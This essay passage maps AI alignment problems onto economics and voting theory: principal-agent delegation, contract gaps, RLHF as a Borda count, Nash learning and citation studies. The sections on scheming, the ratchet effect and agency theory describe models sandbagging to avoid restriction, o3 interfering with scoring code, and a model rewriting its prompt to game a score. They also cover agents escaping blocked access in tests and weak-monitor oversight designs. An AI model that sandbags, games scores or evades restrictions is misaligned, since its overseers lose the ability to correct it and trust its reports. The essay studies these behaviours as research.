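Inferring wants from possibly mistaken choices is mathematically the same problem in economics and machine learning. Bernheim's decision process corresponds to Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, and in both settings, reversing the signs of both the wants and the decision process leaves the choices unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann cite neither Bernheim nor Kőszegi and Rabin, so they probably arrived independently at the basic observation, which is simple enough for anyone to find. The argument about simplicity was their own, and it strengthens the economists' case that some assumption must come from outside the data.

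Radical interpretation is a partial match because it has the same structure but also treats the meanings of words as unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann don't cite Quine, Davidson or Lewis, and neither does Bernheim. Lewis did draw on decision theory, citing Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*. The later authors could have taken from Lewis a clear statement of two separate requirements, both of which an AI system needs: one on how people pursue their desires and one on which desires they may have.

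Ideal-advisor theories and coherent extrapolated volition also partly match. Both rely on what a person would want if their errors were corrected, but Railton's theory concerns one person's good and Yudkowsky's proposal has to combine everyone's wishes. An objection that refutes Railton's definition may show only that Yudkowsky's procedure would be less accurate. Of the objections to ideal-advisor theories, Rosati's applies best to Yudkowsky's proposal, because people can reject a procedure's authority even when its answers are accurate.

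## Delegating to an agent with hidden aims and abilities

People who delegate work to an AI system often can't tell what it is trying to do, what it is able to do, or what it did while nobody was watching. Economists' theory of delegation covers these problems, and several papers from 2026 apply it to AI.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates *moral hazard*, or hidden action, with a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 to the owner and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one-third to two-thirds, but the owner can't see whether the miner works hard. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing from working harder, so he shirks, and the owner makes $1,000 on average before paying him. Suppose hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $33. A $100 bonus for a good find, with no other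 pay, is then just enough to make hard work worthwhile, and the owner makes $1,433 on average after paying it. The miner earns $67 on average, about $33 more than his effort cost him. This surplus is an *agency rent*, which the agent gets because the principal can't see everything.

*Adverse selection*, or hidden information, arises before the two sides agree on anything. George Akerlof's 1970 example was used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. Buyers will pay at most $7,000. If owners of good cars want $8,000, they withdraw them, and only the bad cars remain. A warranty can help, because it costs more to offer on a bad car. Economists call the hidden trait, here the car's quality, the agent's *type*.

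### What fills the gaps in a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a reward function as an incomplete contract and compare a robot with a human worker. Both are rewarded for each box they carry across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. The worker walks around the vase, even though the worker's contract doesn't mention vases either.

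Human contracts contain implied terms, which courts and customs supply when the written terms don't cover a situation. A worker who breaks a vase while moving boxes may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Designers could penalize a robot doing the same job for changing anything except the boxes, but that would sometimes be wrong. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robust solution must let AI systems consult human norms, since nobody can write all the norms into a reward function.

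They wrote this in 2018, and language models have since learned a great deal about implied terms from human writing. A current model would probably know that it shouldn't break the vase. But it doesn't face a lawsuit or a bad reputation, and its training may reward something else. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to be helpful that learns to write long answers because they score well.

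*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the same comparison with incomplete contracts and adds that, even if AI agents are optimizers, we can't be sure what they are optimizing. Economists usually have a better idea of what the agent wants. The mine owner can't see the miner's effort, but he knows that the miner likes money and dislikes digging.

### Old names for scheming

AI researchers use *scheming* for an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users don't share. Two newer terms distinguish when the harm occurs. In *covert subversion*, the system secretly works against people now. In *deferred subversion*, it behaves well to gain trust and access, which it uses against them later. Rauba and colleagues call both terms unnecessary because they think mechanism design already has names for these behaviors.

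| AI term | Counterpart proposed by Rauba and colleagues | What matches | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Agency loss | Both involve diverging goals and private information | Scheming is behavior, while agency loss is a shortfall in results |
| Covert subversion | Moral hazard | The principal can't see what the agent does | The agent's aim is hidden too |
| Deferred subversion | Adverse selection | The agent hides what type it is | The agent first earns trust, then exploits it |

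Scheming is only one possible cause of agency loss. The mine owner suffers some agency loss even under the best contract, since he could pay the miner less if he could watch him work, but nobody deceives him. He can predict exactly what the miner will do at each level of pay, so he can set a bonus that works. People who supervise a covertly subversive system don't know its aims, so they don't know what incentive would change its behavior. Covert subversion therefore combines moral hazard and adverse selection.

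Deferred subversion fits adverse selection less well, because the agent behaves well at first to win trust. A used car with hidden defects involves no such strategy. The economist Joel Sobel's 1985 model of credibility is a closer match. In it, an adviser may be a friend or an enemy, and the enemy gives honest advice until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. Rauba and colleagues are right that economists had the idea first, but an engineer who looked it up under "adverse selection" would mostly find work on used cars and insurance.

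They concede that the distinction between hidden types and hidden actions is less clear for AI, because it isn't obvious when an AI system enters a contract. They suggest treating public deployment as that moment. But developers keep testing and retraining systems after deployment, so the same concealment could count as either a hidden type or a hidden action.

The economists' terms are more useful when they lead to a remedy. One such remedy is *costly signaling*, in which an agent reveals its type by doing something that would disadvantage other types more, as a seller does by offering a warranty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input might be such a signal, because human corrections disadvantage a misaligned system more than an aligned one. They add that counting how often a system asks probably wouldn't be a sufficient signal.

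### Workers who hide their speed

A model *sandbags* if it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. Economists call a similar problem the *ratchet effect*. Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so factory managers who could have produced more held back.

Suppose a worker could earn an extra $50 this month by working at full speed, but the employer would then raise the quota, which would cost the worker $20 in every later month. A worker who will leave in two months earns more by working at full speed, while one who will stay for a year earns more by hiding how fast they can work.

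*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites experiments in which language models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead developers to restrict them or remove the tested ability. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) shows in a formal model that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can be the best choice for a rational agent. The paper then uses the model to build a method for detecting sandbagging from behavior alone.

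The usual remedy for the ratchet effect is for the employer to promise not to raise the quota, because workers who believe the promise have no reason to hold back. An AI developer can't similarly promise to ignore a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, because the test is meant to determine which safeguards the model needs.

The ratchet effect also requires an agent with a stake in what happens later. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that existing contract models for AI cover a single job or service, and it treats an agent's memory, reputation and continuing identity as design choices. An assistant that retains none of these between tasks seems to have less reason to hide its abilities, unless it cares what happens to other copies or later versions.

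A model might also learn to hold back without planning to. Bergemann and colleagues note that if developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak. Sandbagging therefore only partly matches the ratchet effect.

### Posing as less able

Bergemann and colleagues base their theory on the fact that a system can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but can't pass one that is beyond its ability.

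In a version of their main example, an AI system decides how much of a budget to spend. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The system can observe this amount but aims to spend b more, where b is its *bias*. The human can't observe the right amount but can cap spending. The loss is the squared difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

If the human knew the bias b, and b were at most a half, the best cap would be 1 − b. That cap binds only when the right amount is above 1 − 2b, and in those cases the right amount averages 1 − b. A more biased system should therefore have a lower cap.

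Now suppose the human might be dealing with either of two systems, with equal probability. The less able one can spend at most 0.8 and the more able one can spend up to 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other a bias of 0.4. The human tests the system's ability and sets the cap according to the result:

| | More able system has the smaller bias | More able system has the larger bias |
|---|---|---|
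| Best caps if the human knew everything (less able, more able) | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Best caps if the system can underperform | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.71 for both |
| Average loss with full knowledge | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Average loss using the test | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Average loss without the test | 0.047 | 0.047 |

When the more able system is less biased, passing the harder test earns it a higher cap, so it has no reason to underperform. The less able system would also like the higher cap but can't pass the test. The human does as well as someone who knew the system's bias and ability from the start. There is also no ratchet effect, because the human wouldn't want to change the cap after learning them.

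When the more able system is also more biased, the human would like to give it the lower cap, but it would then deliberately fail the test to get the higher one. The human therefore does best by giving both systems the same cap, which makes the test useless. Delegating is still better than always spending half the budget, which would give a loss of 0.083.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias rises and then falls with ability, the best policy sets one cap for all systems in a middle range of ability and gives more freedom to those that prove they are very capable.

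The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI require stronger safeguards for more capable models. If scoring lower on capability tests brings a model more freedom, a strategic model has a reason to underperform. A lower score may not always bring more freedom, though, because some safeguards, such as protection against theft, needn't restrict what the model itself can do.

The results hold only if the human knows how a system's bias changes with its ability, which is close to what developers most want to find out. They also require that weak systems be unable to look strong. METR caught o3 interfering with scoring code, so some systems can get a high score without the ability the score is supposed to measure.

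### What the standard theory lacked

In textbook mechanism design, an agent has private information and can claim to be any type, while the principal knows what actions are possible. Bergemann and colleagues made the agent's abilities part of its hidden type. They also limited which types it can imitate, using an idea that Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in 1986. Their agent acts after it reports, often with new information, so a mechanism has to deter it from lying about its type and then disobeying.

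The *revelation principle*, a standard result, still holds under these changes. If a designer can achieve an outcome with some mechanism, the designer can also achieve it with one in which the system does best by being honest and obedient. This leaves the designer far fewer mechanisms to consider.

The spending caps come from an older theory of *delegation*, which goes back to work by Bengt Holmström in the 1970s. In this theory, the principal can't use payments and instead limits the agent's options. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) compares the economists' work with that of a parallel school, which classifies the same problem as "institutional control". AI developers would probably call it setting permissions.

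Bergemann and colleagues also ask how a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one. Their monitor can see how biased the stronger system is but not what the right action is, and it may be biased itself. The human could let the monitor approve or reject the stronger system's involvement, limit that system's options, or set its rewards. Giving the monitor more control lets it correct more of the stronger system's bias, but also lets it impose its own.

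Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the stronger system's is either 0 or 0.3. Their formulas imply that if the chance of the larger bias is below about 9%, the monitor should only approve or reject. Between about 9% and 12%, it should limit the options, and above about 12%, it should set the rewards.

They also construct a menu of reward schedules that leads to the right action every time, even if the human knows only the limits of the monitor's bias. Each schedule cancels one level of bias in the stronger system. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the stronger system sometimes takes an extreme action that is very bad for the monitor, so the monitor picks honestly. This depends on the monitor never making mistakes. If it misjudges the stronger system's bias by 0.05, the stronger system takes an extreme action 5% of the time.

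### Whether AI agents respond to incentives

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* observes that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Sometimes the agent is really the company that provides the model. A customer who pays by the amount of text the model produces may not be able to tell whether the company has switched to a cheaper one. This is ordinary moral hazard, and the usual theory applies.

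*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that secretly chooses both a model and how much computing effort to spend. The principal pays a fixed share of the value produced, and the agent switches models once that share passes a threshold. When learning algorithms played the principal and the agent in simulations, both came close to the strategies that the theory predicts. But these algorithms are designed to maximize their payoffs. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that treating AI agents as money-maximizers partly confuses them with their providers.

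In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested language models by giving an agent two options. It could answer its own question for 0.35 points, or it could instead discover a hidden hazard in its partner's task, at a cost in points. Discovering the hazard earned the team 1 point, of which the agent received a set share. When the cost was 0.10 points, the agent gained more by helping only if its share was above 0.45, although helping benefited the team at any share.

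With scripted partners who always did their part, three models followed this prediction closely across nine different costs:

| Model | Helped when the share was 0.05 too low | At the break-even share | When the share was 0.05 higher than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | Over 99% |

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 98% of the decisions in which helping lost it points, although it always identified the option that earned more points. Opus helped in 46% of such decisions, mostly when the share was much too low. In their explanations, the models sometimes accepted the loss and put the partner's safety first.

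Fable was much less helpful in a version where the models had to complete the whole task together. It looked for the hazard 56% of the time when looking was free and 6% of the time when it cost 0.15. Its willingness to help was therefore not a stable trait. Because these experiments used explicit payoffs, they show that some models can follow a stated incentive, but not that an incentive would change the behavior of a system with a hidden aim.

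Malenfant also had models rewrite their own prompts to raise the score. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its checks for hazards fell from 51% to 0.3%. The hazard had always been the option that looked best, so the new prompt let the model avoid it without checking. Removing this pattern cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero. The score rewarded results, as the miner's bonus does, and the model got them without doing the intended work.

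### Whether agency theory counts against catastrophe

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems get better and better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and some gain influence until people can no longer correct them. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists' research on agency doesn't support this scenario. He argued that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest rents and failures. He knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. A twelve-year-old monarch looking for someone to run the kingdom isn't obviously worse off if the candidates are cleverer. Hanson put the burden of proof on those who think AI is different.

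In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replied that regents and advisers have often overthrown young monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya lasted 36 days. Armstrong argued that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions strong enough to punish betrayal, and that powerful AI systems might escape them. A commenter objected that these cases prove little unless child rulers lost power more often than adults. The objection is fair, but Armstrong's point about enforcement doesn't depend on these examples.

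In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked for models in which the agent is more intelligent than the principal. After searching at length and asking several contract theorists, they found two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assumed that the principal knew every action the agent could take and that contracts were enforceable. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing theory provided little evidence either way. They added that Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large rents, because AI systems could accumulate ordinary ones until they had more influence than people.

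Newer work fills some of this gap. Bergemann and colleagues model a system that may know and do things its designer can't. They answer Hanson that greater ability can help or hurt, depending on how bias changes as ability grows. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows that delegating a decision to a better-informed agent can leave the principal worse off. A principal who chooses optimally whether to delegate avoids this, because she can always decide for herself. That supports Hanson, provided people can still refuse to delegate and can tell when they should.

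In other models, the principal hasn't thought of every possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) considers a buyer who has overlooked some of the costs a contractor might have. If she has overlooked only higher costs, a contractor who has them will tell her, since otherwise he wouldn't get the job. If she has overlooked only lower costs, no contractor will tell her, because she would then offer them all less. Similarly, developers who underestimate what a system can do shouldn't count on the system to correct them.

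All of this still assumes that when Bergemann and colleagues' designer forbids an action, the system can't take it. As long as the system can spend half the budget, the human can keep the average loss to 0.083 or less by capping spending at that level. The model therefore rules out a catastrophe by assumption.

Real restrictions are less reliable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a July 2026 report from OpenAI that models in a security test had gained internet access that was supposed to be blocked and compromised part of another company's infrastructure. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These events show that agents can sometimes do what they are forbidden to do, but not how often restrictions fail in normal use, because developers had switched off some of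 the usual safeguards in both tests.

Brunnermeier also argues that delegation to AI is more than the familiar principal-agent problem. The mine owner doesn't know how hard the miner worked, but he knows what hard work is. With AI, people may lack the concepts to describe what the system is doing, which Brunnermeier calls *asymmetric understanding*. His argument is openly speculative, but if it is right, designers couldn't list the types of system they might face, and every model of the kind Bergemann and colleagues use starts with such a list.

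### Where the theory carries over

The match with economics is exact when the agent is a company that runs AI systems for money, because the standard models apply to it directly, but only partial when the agent is the AI system itself. Courts and reputations fill the gaps in a worker's contract but not those in a machine's reward function. Scheming also combines problems that economists usually study separately, and it involves aims that they usually assume they know. Rauba and colleagues have found a real jangle, in which the same problem has different names, but replacing the new terms with "moral hazard" and "adverse selection" would create a jingle, in which different problems share a name.

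The 2026 work weakens Hanson's argument by showing that more capable agents can be harder to control even when every restriction holds. It doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, since its models exclude the enforcement failures that Armstrong had in mind. Its most practical result is that developers shouldn't rely on a model's test score if the model would gain from a lower one.

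## Combining many people's preferences: voting theory and training on human feedback

The owner of the gold mine was one person who knew what he wanted. A chatbot serves millions of people who want different things, and its developer usually trains it on the judgments of many raters who disagree.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017. If 60 raters prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other, the reward model has to give each answer a single score. Fitting the reward model therefore applies a voting rule, which is any procedure that turns many conflicting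 rankings into one.

### A model of one person's uncertainty

The formula behind reward models began in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed that an item's perceived strength varies from moment to moment along a bell curve centered on a fixed value. When people compare two items, they pick whichever seems stronger at the time, so how often they pick one over the other indicates how far apart the two fixed values are.

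In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used a simpler formula to rank chess players from tournament results. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952. Each item has a strength u, and the probability that i beats j is

uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ).

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Daniel McFadden brought it into economics in the 1970s. If r is the logarithm of u, the formula is the two-option case of the softmax in Rust's model. Thurstone's version draws the shocks from a bell curve instead of the Gumbel distribution Rust uses.

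Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the sum of log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))) over all comparisons. But Thurstone used randomness to describe a single person's judgment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model is given the answers but not who compared them or why, and they call this missing information *hidden context*. A 60–40 split looks the same whether every rater is unsure or two groups firmly disagree.

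### An accidental Borda count

In the 18th century Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that each voter give an option one point for every option they rank below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers in the same order as this *Borda count*. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

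Slightly raising an answer's score changes the loss in proportion to the gap between its predicted and actual average win rates, so at the best fit this gap is essentially zero for every answer. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the answers that win more often must have higher scores. An answer's average win rate is its Borda score on a different scale.

Suppose 60 people rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A:

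| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Borda score | Fitted reward, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | −1.24 |

A beats B by 60 to 40, but B wins the count. This happens because everyone ranks C below B, so including C adds 100 points to B's score and only 60 to A's. The fitted model also predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, though only 40% do.

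Training magnifies the difference. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a popular method that has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model. With its usual drift penalty of 0.1, a model that starts by giving A and B equally often ends up giving A 98% of the time. If C is included and all three start equally likely, the model ends up giving B 95% of the time.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for ranking three or more options from people's rankings, not just Borda's, has at least one of three faults. The rule lets other options affect how two options compare, overrides some unanimous preference, or lets one person decide everything.

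The result could reverse if developers clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. Many do this, discarding the minority's choices as noise, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The fitted rewards then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

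Raters could also change the result by lying. If 21 of the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, B would fall to 119 points and A would win with 120. *Random dictatorship*, a rule that follows one rater chosen at random, removes the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example.

A Borda count also tends to give extreme preferences too little weight if the goal is the highest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grants. The opposite policy is also risky because it would favor whoever has the most extreme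 preferences.

### Overruling everyone

Once researchers knew that preference learning was a voting rule, they could test it against voting theorists' standards. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested it against two of them in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the final ranking to agree with the majority on every pair of answers, whenever such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it.

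Every standard voting rule, including Borda's, meets the unanimity requirement. But a reward model must also score answers nobody has rated, so it scores answers by their features. Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the usual training method can violate both requirements.

A simplified version of an example from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this can happen even with one rater. Three answers differ in two features. The rater values the first feature at 0.5 per unit and the second at 1:

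| Answer | Features | Rater's value | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| R | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Q | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted weight vector can have a length of at most 1. Putting almost all of the weight on the first feature separates P most clearly from Q and R, but it also ranks Q above R. When several raters disagree, no explicit limit is needed, because a large gap in reward produces a heavy loss on the comparisons made by raters with the opposite view.

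Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models, including small neural networks, can fail in the same way. They also prove that choosing comparisons evenly across all directions in feature space restores unanimity under certain conditions, but not majority consistency.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured such failures on real rankings. People in groups of five had each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. A standard linear reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The researchers' method cut these rates to 0.4% and 1.7%.

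The reversed unanimous preferences are clear failures, but the reversed majorities are harder to judge because some were probably three-to-two votes, and Borda's rule also overrules some majorities. The comparison also favors the new method because it is designed to reduce reversals on the same rankings used to count them.

### Copies that change the result

In the 60–40 example, C could be a reworded version of B that everyone likes slightly less. Voting theorists call such options *clones*. Borda's rule fails the requirement, introduced by Nicolaus Tideman in 1987, that adding clones shouldn't change who wins.

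Near-copies of a response can change which response ranks first, even if raters are evenly split between the copies. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 75% prefer Y to Z. X's win rates add up to 1.20 and Y's to 1.15, so X ranks first. Adding a paraphrase of Z raises the totals to 1.80 for X and 1.90 for Y, so Y overtakes X although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so this could well happen in training data.

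*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposed giving less weight to answers that have close neighbors. If Z and its paraphrase count half each, X is ahead again. In a small test with AI-written answers to one prompt and AI raters, adding clones changed the standard rewards much more than it changed the weighted ones. Someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close, the same difficulty Wulff and Mata had with personality scales.

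### How much satisfaction is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how far a trained model can fall short of what would make people happiest on average. They define a model's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility people get from the model.

Suppose 20% of users value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Users choose noisily, picking the answer they value more 99% of the time when the values differ by 1, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1. X then wins about half of its comparisons against every other answer, so there is no reason in the data to prefer it, even though its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. This happens because a preference ten times as strong has far less than ten times the effect on the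 vote.

If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at this level of noise. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves that guarantee, while RLHF's guarantee is worse. If training also limits drift from the base model, RLHF can do far worse still, because the reward model may be inaccurate about the answers the base model tends to give. These are worst-case results, and Gölz and colleagues didn't measure distortion in a deployed model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups of users at once.

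Nash learning doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers raters would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. In the 60–40 example, that policy always gives A. Sometimes no answer beats all the others, as when a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Each answer then loses to another by two to one, so Nash learning gives each one a third of the time.

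Germain Kreweras had proposed this solution for elections long before, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name *maximal lotteries*. Halpern and colleagues note that others rediscovered it independently as the "game theory method" and the "von Neumann winner".

### Tests on real models

Nash learning has faults of its own. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, compared it with DPO:

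| Requirement | DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an answer up someone's ranking never makes it less likely | Met | Met only if the drift penalty is large enough |
| Adding a rater who ranks an answer first never makes it less likely | Not met | Not met |
| Two batches of data have the same effect in either order | Met | Not met |

The experiments used 1,399 sets of rankings from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset, and starting probabilities from real language models. In one case, adding a rater who ranked an answer first cut that answer's probability under DPO from 87% to 27%, because the rater's ranking of the other answers raised a rival answer's score more than the first answer's. In another case, Nash learning put almost all the probability on one of two answers, depending on which batch of rankings came first.

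A Borda count never penalizes an answer for gaining a supporter, so DPO is less like a Borda count than its ranking of answers suggests. The largest DPO failures depended on base models that strongly favored one answer at the start, and the effect was negligible when all answers started out equally likely.

Holliday and colleagues then fine-tuned three families of open models on these rankings. DPO reproduced nearly all the predicted failures, and Nash learning was again often sensitive to the order of the data. With a small change, they write, another training method would become a true probabilistic Borda count and meet all three requirements, but they tested only DPO and Nash learning.

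Most of these failures were predicted before anyone looked for them in trained models. The best case of practice coming first involves *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Alexander Wei and colleagues had shown in 2023 that many work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues traced part of the problem to training data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of which in the reward model's input. They measured how often reward models scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one:

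| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 4% |
| Trained on both | 25% |
| Trained on both, predicting a range of scores and using a pessimistic one | 13% |

The pessimistic model judged helpfulness nearly as accurately as the standard one (66% compared with 68%). This is the most realistic test of a remedy among these studies, but Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot.

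### Fair terms among people who disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live. He called this *reasonable pluralism* and looked for terms of cooperation that people with different outlooks could each accept as fair. Earlier he had proposed that people choose principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their place in society.

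Iason Gabriel applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers should look for fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into machines. He considered agreement on human rights, the veil of ignorance and voting theory as ways to find such principles.

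In the 60–40 example, the vote totals are the same whether A is merely more formal than B or mocks the minority's religion, so a voting rule treats both cases the same way. Rawls would probably say that a majority may decide the tone but not whether a widely used system insults a minority's faith, since the minority couldn't reasonably accept a rule that allowed it.

Vote totals aren't enough to apply even a fairness standard that uses only people's own utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. With one comparison per rater, an indifferent population looks the same as a deeply divided one, but two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish them under some conditions.

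Voting theory also takes the list of voters as given. The raters who train a chatbot are often paid crowdworkers, who may have little in common with the people its answers affect. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least power to correct the system. He concludes that alignment depends on institutions that let people contest how a system behaves, as well as on its training.

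Voting theory is still necessary under fair terms. Rawls's principles might rule out the mocking answer, but they won't determine which of two acceptable answers should score higher.

### An exact match, found repeatedly

Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry score to each answer ranks the answers exactly as a Borda count would, provided raters compare all pairs equally often. The match is only partial when the reward model has to generalize from features, because it can then rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. The match is also partial for the trained model's probabilities, which depend on the base model. Nash learning without a penalty for drifting from the base model exactly matches the voting rule called maximal lotteries. Political philosophy is mainly about who should have a say and what a vote may decide, so it matches voting theory only loosely.

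The Borda result is one of the most often rediscovered in this field. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Zermelo in 1929 and report that Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated it in nearly its present form in 2009, eight years before Christiano and colleagues' paper. Ge and colleagues list nine other papers linking voting theory to RLHF that appeared during the eight months they worked on theirs.

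AI developers probably missed a useful lesson from Anderson's theorem and Tideman's work on clones, which is that the choice of answers to compare affects which answer wins. But none of these studies shows that a different voting rule makes a deployed chatbot better. An easier first step would be to record who made each comparison and what they were asked to judge, since hidden disagreement and unfairness to a minority are hard to detect without that information.

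## How far apart the research communities are

Cases such as the Borda result show that a finding can fail to spread from one field to another, but not how often that happens. Researchers measure the distance between fields by comparing citations, co-authorship and word use. There seems to be no study of how often alignment papers cite economics or philosophy. The closest studies cover AI research as a whole or compare groups within it.

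### What AI researchers cite

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced citations to and from AI papers since 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. A summary on a co-author's website, *evolution of AI*, adds that AI researchers have come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. Social scientists, in turn, seemed to take few ideas from AI. Their citations of AI papers didn't keep pace with the number published, and they were especially unlikely to cite conference papers and industry research, which AI researchers were producing more of.

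A falling share of citations to philosophy doesn't prove that AI researchers overlooked relevant work there, because the share also falls when papers cite more work from other fields. If a typical paper once cited two works of philosophy among 20 references and now cites two among 50, the share has dropped from 10% to 4%.

It is unclear whether AI research has become more open since then. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Their abstract reports growing reliance on outside disciplines, but their measure of how widely papers spread their references barely changed. This measure, the entropy of a paper's references across disciplines, is higher when the references are spread more evenly. It averaged about 1.9 for machine learning and 1.5 for the other branches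 of AI. With natural logarithms, a paper would score about 1.9 if it divided its references equally among seven disciplines, and 1.5 if it divided them among between four and five.

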